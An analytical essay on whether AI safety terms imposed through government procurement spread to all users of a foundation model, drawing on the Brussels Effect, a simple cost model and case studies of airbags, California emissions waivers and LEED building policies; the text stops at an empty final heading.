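# Do safety requirements set by one large customer spread to every user of a foundation model?

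## How one buyer's requirement can reach everyone else

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and then uses in many different products. The same model may answer a student's question in a free app, write code inside a bank and summarise files for a ministry. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and only a few companies make them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Governments also buy these models, through procurement, which means buying under set rules and contract terms. Those terms can require a safety property, such as that the model refuses to help with a certain kind of weapon or that an outside auditor has checked the developer's security.

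A vendor that faces such a demand has three choices. It can give the property to all its users, because one product is simpler to maintain than two. It can build a separate version for the customer who asked and leave the general product unchanged. Or it can refuse the sale. Only the first choice helps anyone besides the buyer, and it is the one people hope for when they propose using government purchasing to make AI safer for the public. Whether a vendor chooses it depends mostly on where in the product the property is implemented and on what other users think of the property.

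### The layers of an AI product

An AI product has several parts, and the vendor can change many of them without changing the rest. The model learns its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from training data. Post-training, a later stage of training, shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. The vendor then adds filters and a system prompt. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. All of this runs on servers, and customers use it under a contract with a usage policy that limits what they may do with the model. The company also has practices for vetting staff, testing models and guarding the weights against theft.

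A buyer can aim a requirement at any of these layers. The price of serving that buyer alone differs enormously between them.

| Layer | Example of a requirement | What a separate version takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out texts on making pathogens | A second training run, and a second model to maintain |
| Post-training | Refuse a class of requests | Another round of tuning and testing, starting from the same weights |
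| Filter | Block a class of requests or answers | A setting on the customer's account |
| System prompt | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | A different text |
| Hosting | Keep data on servers in one country | Servers set apart, running the same weights |
| Contract | Forbid certain uses | A different clause |
| Company practice | Submit to an outside audit | Often nothing will do, since there is only one company |

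*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines whether EU rules on AI would spread to other markets. It uses the term "fork" for the point where a product splits into two versions. A fork early in development is expensive. If a rule demands more representative training data, for example, the developer may have to collect new data and train again, then maintain two lines of development and lose the economies of scale that make one big model worthwhile. Forking late costs little because a small change to the product can be enough. After a 2018 revision of the European rules on driver assistance, Tesla cut back Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Similarly, if a chatbot must identify itself as a machine, the vendor can add a line of text that only European visitors see.

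Early forks have become more expensive since then. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs for released models. The $500 million is the better guide to the cost of a second version, because most of the $5 billion went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, and a developer that already knows how to build a model need not repeat all that work. A second run on this scale could still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and budgets have kept growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though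 those sums cover far more than final training runs.

Post-training is an intermediate case. Siegmann and Anderljung count fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of data, among the cheaper late changes. But they leave open how much it can alter a model's behaviour. If it can't produce the required property, a developer who wants separate versions has to split them earlier, at the training run.

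A separate version for one customer is easy to create through the system prompt and hard to spot. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that US procurement guidance recognises several layers of system prompts, which can come from the model's developer, the organisation that deploys it and third-party vendors. Developers usually leave these prompts out of the documents they publish about their models, so two customers could be using noticeably different products under the same name.

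### When a separate version pays

The vendor's decision comes down to four quantities. Let N be the number of other users. Let c be the net cost of giving each of them the property, that is, the running cost and the lost sales, less what they would pay for it. Let F be the fixed cost of a separate version, and V the profit from the customer before either cost. Giving the property to everyone leaves the vendor with V − cN. A separate version leaves V − F, and refusing the sale leaves nothing. The vendor takes whichever is largest, so:

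- it ships one version if cN is below both F and V;
- it builds a separate version if F is below both cN and V;
- it refuses if V is the smallest of the three.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The vendor has 10 million other users and a separate version costs $20 million.

| Cost per user (c) | Cost for all users (cN) | Separate version (F) | Profit from customer (V) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
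| $0.50 | $5m | $20m | $50m | Everyone gets the property |
| $4 | $40m | $20m | $50m | The customer gets a separate version |
| $4 | $40m | $20m | $10m | The vendor refuses the sale |

The size of the customer determines whether the vendor makes the sale, but has less effect on whether the property spreads. Once V exceeds both costs, the choice between one version and two depends only on whether c is above or below F/N, which is $2 in the example. At $4 per user, even a contract worth $50 billion would get a separate version. A buyer who wants the property to spread would do better to make the contract require it in the general product. A separate version would then not satisfy the contract, so the vendor would have to compare V with cN alone. At $4 per user and a profit of $50 million, everyone would get the property and the vendor would still be $10 million ahead.

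The ratio F/N also gives a rough estimate of the difference between layers. Suppose a second training run costs $500 million and the product has 10 million users. The threshold is then $50 per user, and a property would cost the vendor that much only if users disliked it a good deal. If switching a filter on for one account instead costs $100,000 in engineering time, the threshold is one cent. More users lower the threshold further, so a requirement met at a late layer is less likely to spread through a popular product than through a niche one. A property implemented in a filter will spread only if its net cost per user is close to zero or negative.

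A vendor that would once have limited a safety filter to the customer who required it might well now apply it to every user, because filters have become much cheaper to run. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its first set of filters against dangerous requests had raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. For the newer filters, *Exstill* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% of computing, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of traffic.

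Other properties stay expensive because they need people. According to a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and that number has to grow with the user base as long as the work is hard to automate. Requiring human oversight of a model's answers would have the same effect, because each new customer would add to the wage bill even after the vendor had designed the system. F also includes costs beyond engineering, since the vendor must work out which users should get which version, and must document and test both. A company that already maintains a special edition for some customers has paid much of this, so it is more likely to put the next requirement into that edition too.

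Sometimes c is negative, meaning that the other users would pay more for the property than it costs to supply. The vendor then wants to give it to everyone, whatever a separate version costs. If it has not already done so, the usual reason is the cost of development, so the large customer makes a difference only by helping to pay for that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that development costs $8 million and that the vendor would earn 50 cents from each of the 10 million other users, or $5 million. The vendor would not develop the property on its own, but it would if a customer's contract put more than $3 million towards development, and then everybody would benefit. If development cost only $4 million, the vendor would have gone ahead without the customer.

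For safety, c could plausibly be negative, because most users cannot judge safety for themselves and may take a demanding buyer's approval as a sign of quality. Siegmann and Anderljung report mixed evidence from other products. Consumers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark for product safety as a sign of quality, but those in some other regions may not accept the higher price.

### Bradford's conditions and their use for AI

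Economists and lawyers have studied the same decision when the requirement comes from a government's law instead of a customer. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) named the way EU rules become global without a treaty. The spread is de facto when companies choose to apply an EU rule everywhere, and de jure when other states copy the rule into their own law. De facto spread more closely resembles spread through purchasing.

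*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for a jurisdiction's standards to spread abroad. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. And the firm's production must be non-divisible, meaning that keeping different standards for different markets is illegal, technically impossible or uneconomic.

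Market size corresponds to V. American carmakers that sold almost no cars in the EU could ignore its directive on scrapping old vehicles, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with a strong presence there adjusted. Bradford says that a large market, capable regulators, strict rules and immobile consumers only make a firm comply inside the EU. The firm will apply the standard abroad only if there is also non-divisibility, which in the terms above means that F is larger than cN.

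Bradford's examples show that a rule can spread for different reasons. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals regulation because separate production would have cost too much. The EU's veto of General Electric's $42 billion bid for Honeywell in 2001 ended the deal worldwide, although the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Other practices can vary by country. Film distributors used region codes on DVDs to keep release dates, content and prices different around the world, and employers pay different minimum wages in different countries. A filter that a vendor switches on by account resembles a region code because it can differ between customers, but the model's weights are closer to Dow's chemicals because producing separate versions can be expensive.

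A company's ability to apply different standards in different markets can also change. Bradford thought Google had to follow European privacy standards everywhere because it could not isolate its European data, but she warned that new technology might make this possible. Later evidence on websites shows that many firms can separate European users cheaply. Some companies keep one standard even when they could apply several. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford said they do this because they want a uniform global brand and value being seen to have high standards.

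Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. In their model, a firm first decides whether to stay in the EU, then whether to sell one product everywhere or a separate version for the EU, though they note that in practice firms make both decisions at once. They expected companies to follow parts of the Act outside the EU even where the law didn't require it, especially for products like medical devices, where a change can mean repeating the studies that prove a device safe. For foundation models, they expected the requirements to spread if compliance meant changing the model itself, but to spread little if fine-tuning or filtering was enough.

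They expected requirements on most government uses of AI to spread little, because those markets tend to be regional, but made an exception for cases where governments buy from global vendors. Frontier models fit this exception well, because the same few companies sell to ministries and to the public. They also described how a private customer could pass a requirement on to a model's developer. A firm that uses a language model to summarise job applicants' answers may need the underlying model to meet certain rules, and could require this in its contract with the developer. The developer may be able to comply more cheaply than the firm, and can charge extra for it.

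Their other forecast, that foreign legislators would imitate the Act, has so far proved less accurate. Bologa, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that few countries have imitated it. Norway is taking the Act into its own law, while Switzerland prefers to adjust its existing laws. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the Act will set a global standard with the view that it is one approach among several. Neither point shows what companies do with their products.

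### Laws and purchase terms

The comparison with the EU is imperfect because the Brussels Effect starts from a law, which is much stronger than a purchase term. A purchase term binds only vendors that choose to sell to that buyer. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an EU regulation automatically binds everyone who operates in the single market, including private companies, and the AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU when their systems affect people inside it.

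A company that rejects a purchase term loses one contract, whereas a company that rejects an EU rule loses a whole consumer market. A law also applies to all rivals in the same market, while a purchase term leaves a rival free to skip the government's business and offer everyone else a less restricted model. Any users who switch to that rival count as lost sales in c. Concentration in the industry may reduce this competitive disadvantage a little. Siegmann and Anderljung note that large technology companies, including Google and Facebook, applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide, and they argue that a few big firms can more easily act together so that none of them loses out.

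A government can often set purchase terms without new legislation and revise them at the next contract. That flexibility also makes the terms fragile, because a vendor that added a safety property for one contract may remove it when the contract ends.

### The case for procurement as a lever

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) presents procurement as one of four market mechanisms for governing AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investor due diligence. Its main example is the US military, which it describes as the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion. The military's suppliers, including foreign ones, must meet detailed rules on safety, performance and reporting. The paper also cites Walmart and Apple, which set labour, environmental and quality terms for their suppliers, and NASA's Apollo programme, whose advances in microelectronics,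 software and solar energy were later put to civilian use.

The examples make it plausible that a large buyer can change what suppliers make for that buyer, but they give less evidence on whether the suppliers' other customers got the same thing. The military's total budget is also the wrong measure, since an AI vendor compares its costs with the profit on its own contract. Apollo is the best example of spread to other customers, but it looks like a case of negative c, because civilian buyers wanted better electronics and NASA helped pay to develop them. A safety filter that irritates some users would be harder to sell. Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of meeting such standards can keep smaller firms out, and they do not claim that market forces are enough to protect the public.

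*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require an independent audit of the developer before buying AI for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. The paper presents this as a possible middle ground between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing. The audits would cover the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only in-house.

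How far a requirement spreads depends heavily on the layer it applies to. When all customers use the same weights, a developer that secures them better for the government also secures them better for everyone else. An audit requirement should therefore spread further than a filter requirement, provided the government keeps the audit's scope broad. If the contract requires an audit of only the product the government buys, the vendor can prepare that product and leave the rest unchanged.

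Brundage and colleagues think it unlikely that procurement policies, however strong, will fully address the risks from frontier AI. They note that not every frontier developer sells to governments, and that some, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on releasing products. They are also unsure how far insurers, investors and business customers would fill the gap. The cost condition raises a further concern about developers that do sign contracts, since a vendor can meet every term and still provide the property only to the customer who asked for it.

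### The test for spread

A customer's safety requirement has spread to other users only if they would have lacked the resulting property without that customer. This is easy to misjudge. If the government's version and the public version both refuse to help with a certain weapon, the government's contract may be the reason. But the developer may have planned the refusal anyway, a law may require it, or business customers may have asked for the same thing.

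Nobody can observe what would have happened if the customer had never asked, so the evidence is indirect. Dates are the most useful evidence, because a property that general users had before the contract did not come from it. If a rival vendor that never dealt with the customer added the same property at about the same time, another cause was probably involved. A vendor's own explanation deserves some weight, but companies like to present their safety measures as their own idea. The customer's influence can also be a matter of degree, since its demand may bring a property to everyone two years before it would have arrived anyway.

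## Car safety and emissions rules

In the 1980s the US government bought several thousand Ford cars with driver airbags, when few private buyers could get them. By late 1997 the law required airbags in every new car. A federal rule on crash protection was taking effect in the same years, and the dates and sales figures suggest that this rule and a change in what buyers wanted did much more to spread airbags than the government's order did. California's emissions standards, which gave the "California Effect" its name, also spread mainly through law.

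### The government's airbag order

Carmakers had airbags before the government asked for them. General Motors offered them as an option for the 1974 to 1976 model years. According to Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, the company had tooled up to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags but sold little more than 10,000. Mercedes-Benz announced in January 1983 that it would offer a driver airbag on some of its 1984 models for $800 to $900. Ford had also done some of the development work for the airbag it eventually sold. The technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System* traces several of that airbag's key components to an experimental programme of 1981.

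The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, began two programmes in 1983 and 1984 to show that airbags worked in everyday use. One added airbags to 539 state police cars. In the other, NHTSA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, ordered 5,000 model-year 1985 Ford Tempos with factory-fitted driver airbags. The Defense Department bought another 300 (Roberts, 1989, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*).

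NHTSA paid for the airbags in the 5,000 cars. *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives an estimated cost of $1,050 per car, or about $5.25 million in all. GSA later ordered 1,500 more Tempos, from the 1987 model year. United Press International's *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987) put that contract at $12 million, which works out to $8,000 per complete car.

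The government wanted other buyers to benefit. When the first Ford airbag cars arrived in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped manufacturers would make airbags available to anyone who wanted one, and that companies would order them for their fleets (Dole, 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). GAO expected the project to show whether the industry could produce airbags, whether they were reliable and whether fleet drivers would accept them. It did not expect statistically significant data on deaths and injuries from so few cars.

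The airbags worked well. By March 1989 the Tempos and police cars had covered an estimated 315 million miles, and airbags had inflated in 167 crashes with no severe or critical injuries to drivers. Two airbags had gone off in parked, empty cars, which led to design changes. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 mph. The crash destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could fire the airbag.

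### What Ford offered other buyers

Ford offered the airbag to commercial fleets and, from March 1986, to the public as an $815 option on the Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz. Both cars had a base price of about $9,000. Time magazine reported that buyers had chosen the airbag on only 2% of the 189,000 Tempos and Topazes sold since the start of the 1987 model year, or roughly 3,800 cars, and that Ford had just cut the price to $295. Abeles and colleagues put sales for the whole first year at 10,000 to 12,000. Ford had launched the option mid-season without advertising and was pleased with that figure, though it was reportedly losing money on the option even at $815.

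The losses are easy to understand, because airbags were very expensive in small numbers. A 1988 study for NHTSA estimated what a driver airbag for the Tempo would have to cost at retail, given normal markups. The answer was $815 if Ford made 25,000 and $258 if it made 350,000. Suppose that the price consists of a fixed sum K, shared equally among n cars, and a constant amount v for each car. Then:

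- v + K/25,000 = $815
- v + K/350,000 = $258

Solving the two equations gives a K of about $15 million and a v of about $215. This v is close to NHTSA's 1987 estimate of $220 for a driver airbag at high production levels. The same formula gives a rough price for other volumes.

| Number of airbags | Retail price implied by the formula |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (the first GSA order) | about $3,200 |
| 11,000 (Ford's first year of option sales) | about $1,580 |
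| 25,000 | $815 |
| 189,000 (every Tempo and Topaz in Time's count) | about $295 |
| 350,000 | $258 |

The formula is crude, especially at the top of the table, because a carmaker that expects to build only a few thousand units will spend less on tooling. But it suggests that Ford's reduced price of $295 would have covered its costs only if nearly every buyer had taken the airbag.

It also suggests how much the government's money could have covered. After paying $215 for each of 5,000 airbags, NHTSA would have had about $4.2 million of its $5.25 million left, enough to cover a little over a quarter of the fixed sum. That may have helped bring the airbag to other buyers, since Ford began selling the option to the public thirteen months after the government took delivery. But the federal rule was about to take effect, which gave Ford another reason to start selling airbags in 1986.

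### The federal rule on passive restraints

A passive restraint, unlike an ordinary seat belt, protects people in a crash without their having to do anything. On July 11, 1984, before Ford had delivered any of the government's cars, the Department of Transportation announced that carmakers would have to fit passive restraints to 10% of their cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all of them for 1990. The department would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts by April 1989.

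Carmakers could meet the rule without airbags by using automatic belts, which close around the occupant and were much cheaper. The department expected most companies to choose the belts, so it gave extra credit for airbags by counting each car that had one as one and a half cars during the phase-in.

Many carmakers at first chose automatic belts, which were cheaper than airbags. Abeles and colleagues report that Asian companies fitted the belts to nearly everything except their luxury models. In the 1990 model year, American carmakers offered airbags in a third of the cars they sold in the United States, and Japanese carmakers in only 6%. People who bought an inexpensive Japanese car that year therefore went without an airbag, which the same company offered in its luxury models, even though both cars complied with the same rule.

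American companies moved faster. In 1988, Chrysler began making driver airbags standard on six of its car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988). Chrysler, Ford and General Motors together sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990, the first year the rule covered every car.

In August 1989 the Ontario newspaper Whitby Free Press (1989) reported that Ford of Canada would make airbags standard on nine models for 1990 but keep the driver airbag optional on the Tempo and Topaz. Private buyers of the Tempo in Canada still had to pay extra for an airbag more than four years after the first government Tempos arrived. If the government order had caused airbags to become standard equipment, the Tempo should have been among the first cars with standard airbags.

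Buyers' dislike of automatic belts, which were awkward to use, also helped airbags, and some buyers probably chose a car with an airbag to avoid the belts. Buyers had also begun to care more about safety. In the surveys that Abeles and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of consumers ranked it as the most important attribute of a car in the 1980s, compared with roughly a third in the late 1990s. The surveys came from different organisations, so the size of the change is uncertain. Airbags were themselves part of the cause, because advertising for them made people think about safety in the showroom.

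Competition also spread airbags. American companies may have adopted them quickly to stand out from their Japanese rivals. The Japanese companies soon caught up, and by the 1992 model year 54% of their cars sold in the United States had airbags, compared with 49.5% of American ones. In December 1991 Congress passed a transport law that required airbags on both the driver's and the passenger's side in at least 95% of each company's cars built in the year from September 1996, and in all cars built after that. Light trucks followed a year later.

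Abeles and colleagues think that by 1991 airbags were almost certain to become standard even without that year's law, but that regulation had largely forced the race to install them. That seems right, because the 1984 rule already made carmakers pay for some kind of passive restraint. The relevant cost of an airbag was therefore only the extra cost over an automatic belt. Buyers then showed that they preferred airbags.

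The government order deserves less credit. It gave Ford some money and an early customer, and the cars' record on the road was reassuring. It may also have brought forward the airbag option on the Tempo by a year or two. But Mercedes-Benz, which supplied none of the government's cars, was already selling airbags before Ford delivered the first of those cars. By 1989 Mercedes had made airbags standard on all the models it sold in America and was reportedly making money on them.

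### California's emissions standards

The term "California Effect" comes from political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up*, according to ProMarket. It describes the same kind of spread as the Brussels Effect, and California's car exhaust rules are the best-known example. A test on online privacy policies found little sign that the cost of separate versions leads companies to extend strict standards, but a car may be harder to customise than a website.

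California began regulating car emissions early, after research in the 1950s linked worsening air in the south of the state to the growing number of vehicles. When Congress considered national rules in 1967, it first leaned towards stopping every state from setting its own standards for new cars. California's representatives persuaded their colleagues to make an exception for their state, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress kept the ban for other states to avoid what a federal court later called an "anarchic patchwork" of state and federal programmes.

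To use the exception, California adopts a standard and asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, which allows the state to enforce it. The state's standards, taken together, must be at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only on limited grounds, for example if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The federal judge Beryl Howell recounts in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that the agency has granted more than 100 waivers and denied only one in full.

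In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. These states must copy the standards exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, however many states join. By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that the states following them account for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles and 25.4% of new heavy-vehicle registrations.

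Federal rules have also followed California's. The first national emissions standards were largely borrowed from the state. In 1988, California required new cars to have on-board diagnostic systems, which monitor the emissions equipment, and Congress did the same for the whole country two years later. The National Research Council also counts California's 1990 low-emission-vehicle programme among the origins of later federal standards.

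All of this spread happened through law, which Bradford calls de jure spread. The evidence that carmakers voluntarily sold California's cleaner cars everywhere is weaker, and a 1993 court case suggests that at least some were still selling cars outside California that did not meet its standards. New York had adopted those standards, and car dealers there went to court. The judge accepted that the dealers could now sell, and their customers could register, only cars certified for California. The dealers would have had little to complain about if carmakers had already been certifying every car to California's standards.

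When more states adopt the strict standard, companies can still change what they sell in the remaining ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 10 million cars a year, that meeting the strict standard costs $100 per car, and that keeping a second, dirtier version for the other states costs $700 million a year. If only California has the standard and it accounts for a tenth of sales, extending the standard to the other 9 million cars would cost $900 million, so the company keeps two versions. If states with the standard account for 39.7% of sales, upgrading the remaining 6.03 million cars costs $603 million, so selling one version is cheaper. Each state that adopts the standard therefore makes it a little more likely that the rest will get cleaner cars without passing their own law.

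### California's power in 2026

The same arrangement means that many states can lose California's standards at once. Other states may enforce only standards for which California has a waiver, so cancelling a waiver also removes their legal basis for enforcing the same standards.

In 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers, one covering California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035 and two covering heavy trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it overturn a new agency rule by simple majority in the Senate. Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers*, by law professor Ann Carlson, points out that the Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's audit office had both concluded the Act does not apply to waivers. California has sued to overturn the cancellations.

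The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and two in July. The June group included the waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars, which date from the 2009 model year. In September, Howell granted California a preliminary injunction over the four June waivers, finding that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully when it reclassified them as rules. The EPA had stated in its waiver decisions that the waivers were not rules.

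On November 4 senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn that ruling, although by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeals (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The suit over the 2025 cancellations was also still pending. That suit may be harder for California to win, because a court would have to set aside an act of Congress, not just an agency's decision. For now California keeps the older waivers and its exception under the Clean Air Act, but it has lost the 2035 rule unless that suit succeeds.

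### Which features were cheap to leave out

Ford sold the Tempo both with and without an airbag for several years, so keeping a separate version must have cost little. Under the cost condition, airbags should then have become standard only once buyers were willing to pay roughly what an airbag cost. In 1987 most buyers were not, at least at $815. A few years later many were, and carmakers began fitting airbags to whole model lines before the law required it.

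The cost condition treats the cost per user as a constant, but it can depend on how many users there are. The price of the Tempo's airbag fell by more than two-thirds between 25,000 and 350,000 units. A feature can therefore lose money as an option but make sense as standard equipment, and a large enough order from one customer could lead a company to make it standard. The government's 5,000 cars were far too few. An order for 100,000 would have brought the price down to about $365 by the formula above, which would have been much easier to recover from other buyers.

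The car's body is at the other extreme, because selling a weaker one to some customers would require different steel parts, changes to the production line and another round of crash tests. The savings would have to be large to justify that, so if a carmaker strengthens a shared body, all buyers are more likely to get the stronger version. Emissions equipment falls in between. Carmakers can use the same basic engine with different exhaust controls and settings, but they have to develop and certify each combination, which gives them a reason to keep the number small.

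Another disadvantage of exhaust controls is that the buyer gets very little of the benefit. An airbag protects the people in the car, so carmakers could advertise it and charge for it. Cleaner exhaust mostly helps other people, so few drivers in a state without strict standards would pay much extra for it. A model's refusal to help with a biological weapon is more like cleaner exhaust than an airbag, because it protects the public rather than the user who made the request.

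## Green building rules for city buildings in California

By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted green building policies, 33 of which covered only the city's own buildings. Those 33 policies did not apply to private developers, and a statewide green building policy did not take effect until August 2009. These cities offer a better test of the effect of government purchasing than the airbag order, which overlapped with a federal rule. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, found that private developers registered more green buildings in cities that had a rule for their own buildings. The most likely reason is that the rule led more architects and contractors to learn the standard.

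### The standard and what it costs

Most of these policies used LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a voluntary standard that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A building earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up contaminated land, and more points bring a higher grade. The developer registers a project early and receives the certificate after the council approves the finished building, usually two to three years later. Architects, engineers and contractors can become LEED Accredited Professionals by passing an exam, which cost about $350 in 2004.

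A private developer paid less than $3,000 in fees. The extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, and better materials could add much more. But several studies found that LEED buildings rented for 3% to 5% more than similar buildings.

Developers design each building separately, so a green library can stand next to an ordinary office block, and F, the cost of a separate version, is close to zero. A city's rule for its own buildings therefore could not spread to private buildings the way a stronger car body does. Private developers would use LEED only if it paid, so a city that wanted to influence them had to lower c, their net cost of using it.

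### Supply and demand channels

Simcoe and Toffel distinguish between effects on supply and demand. On the supply side, government orders can reduce average costs, as higher production volume did for Ford's airbags, or attract new suppliers whose competition lowers prices. Government orders can also end a standoff in which developers wait for architects to learn a standard while architects wait for developers to ask for it. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2010 study by Kenneth Corts of a similar case, in which local filling stations supplied more ethanol after governments bought cars that could run on either petrol or ethanol.

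On the demand side, a city's purchases can make a little-known label familiar or persuade people that its aims are worth supporting.

Both channels can also work against the policy. Government orders may drive up the price for everyone else if supply is limited, and private buyers may decide that the government is already doing enough. Chiappinelli, Dalò and colleagues studied publicly traded US companies with federal contracts for sustainable products and found no evidence that green sales to the government crowded out private sales.

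A fixed pass mark may also lead suppliers who would have gone further to settle just above it. *The effects of public procurement requirements and voluntary standards* gives some evidence of this, using survey data from 5,127 German firms. Purchasing requirements and voluntary standards each made firms more likely to introduce products with large environmental benefits, but the two together worked less well than their separate effects would suggest. This was probably because tenders used the standards as rigid thresholds.

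### How the study compared cities

Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopted a policy had, on average, more than five times the population of those that did not, and their residents were richer, better educated and more likely to vote for environmental measures. These cities might have had more LEED buildings even without a policy, so Simcoe and Toffel could not simply compare the two groups.

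Simcoe and Toffel first grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they took as a sign of environmental preferences. They then compared adopters only with non-adopters in the same group. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco dropped out because no city without a policy was large enough to compare with them. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and votes on environmental measures, although the matching did not use these factors.

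Simcoe and Toffel next compared 80 cities that had no green building policy but bordered a city that did with 291 similar cities that did not border an adopter. A city that wants green buildings may also give private green projects faster permits, and developers there might be responding to the permits. A neighbouring city with no policy is less likely to do this.

| Outcome | Extra for each year of the policy | As a share of the average total for 2001–2008 |
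|---|---|---|
| Private LEED registrations, adopting cities | 2.1 | 30% |
| Accredited professionals, adopting cities | 9.2 | 22% |
| Private LEED registrations, neighbouring cities | 0.15 | 12% |
| Accredited professionals, neighbouring cities | 0.7 | 10% |

The result for professionals in adopting cities is the least certain of the four, since it is significant only at the 10% level. The percentages are also easy to misread because they compare one year's effect with an average total for eight years. By 2008 the adopting cities' policies had been in place for a little over three years on average, which works out to about seven extra private buildings per city, compared with an average total of 7.4 in the matched sample. This may be why *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, reported that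 LEED had spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a policy.

A policy added 0.56 government registrations a year and nearly four times as many private ones.

Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between cities. Simcoe and Toffel therefore used panel data, which follow the same cities from year to year, to test whether LEED registrations in a city grew faster after the policy than before. This removes the effect of anything constant about a city, such as its climate. Growth sped up in the adopting cities, but there are only a few dozen of them, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The increases in neighbouring cities were small but statistically significant for both buildings and professionals.

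However, the number of accredited professionals in the neighbouring cities was already growing unusually fast before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion of a coming policy may have encouraged people to take the accreditation exam early. That is plausible, but a general rise in regional interest in green building would produce the same pattern. The evidence that the policies increased private adoption is fairly good, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

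### Why more developers used LEED

Simcoe and Toffel consider four explanations: greater awareness of LEED, cheaper inputs from existing suppliers, the entry of new suppliers, and an end to the standoff between developers and professionals.

The researchers argue that if the policies worked by raising awareness, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, where more people would want a LEED building once they had heard of it. They found no such pattern in their main results, whether they measured greenness by Prius ownership, education or votes. This test is not conclusive, because people in the greenest cities may have already known about LEED, so a policy would have raised awareness less there.

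If existing suppliers had cut their prices because of larger volumes or more competition, the effect should have been greatest in small cities, where suppliers had the least business and the fewest rivals. Simcoe and Toffel found little relationship between the effect and city size, and in one comparison the effect was larger where there was more construction.

That leaves new suppliers and the standoff. The growth in accredited professionals is direct evidence that new suppliers entered, but the evidence for the standoff is indirect. The standoff could exist only if more professionals led to more LEED projects and more projects also led to more professionals. A simple correlation between the two can't show which causes which.

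Simcoe and Toffel addressed this with instrumental variables, which are outside factors that change the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. To measure the effect of professionals on projects, they used green building policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Such a policy gives architects across the region a reason to become accredited, but it should not otherwise matter to a developer in a city that far away. They found that doubling the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more private registrations per city by 2008. To measure the effect of projects on professionals, they used the amount of new construction in a city, adjusted for its population, and found that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

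Both effects are positive, as the standoff explanation requires, but this does not prove there was a standoff. The estimate of 0.4 comes from cities with more than 20,000 people and falls to less than 0.1 when smaller cities are included, perhaps because they build so little. It also assumes that distant policies have no other link to local developers. This assumption is questionable around San Francisco Bay, where many of the adopting cities are close together and enthusiasm for green building may have spread across the region.

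### Later evidence

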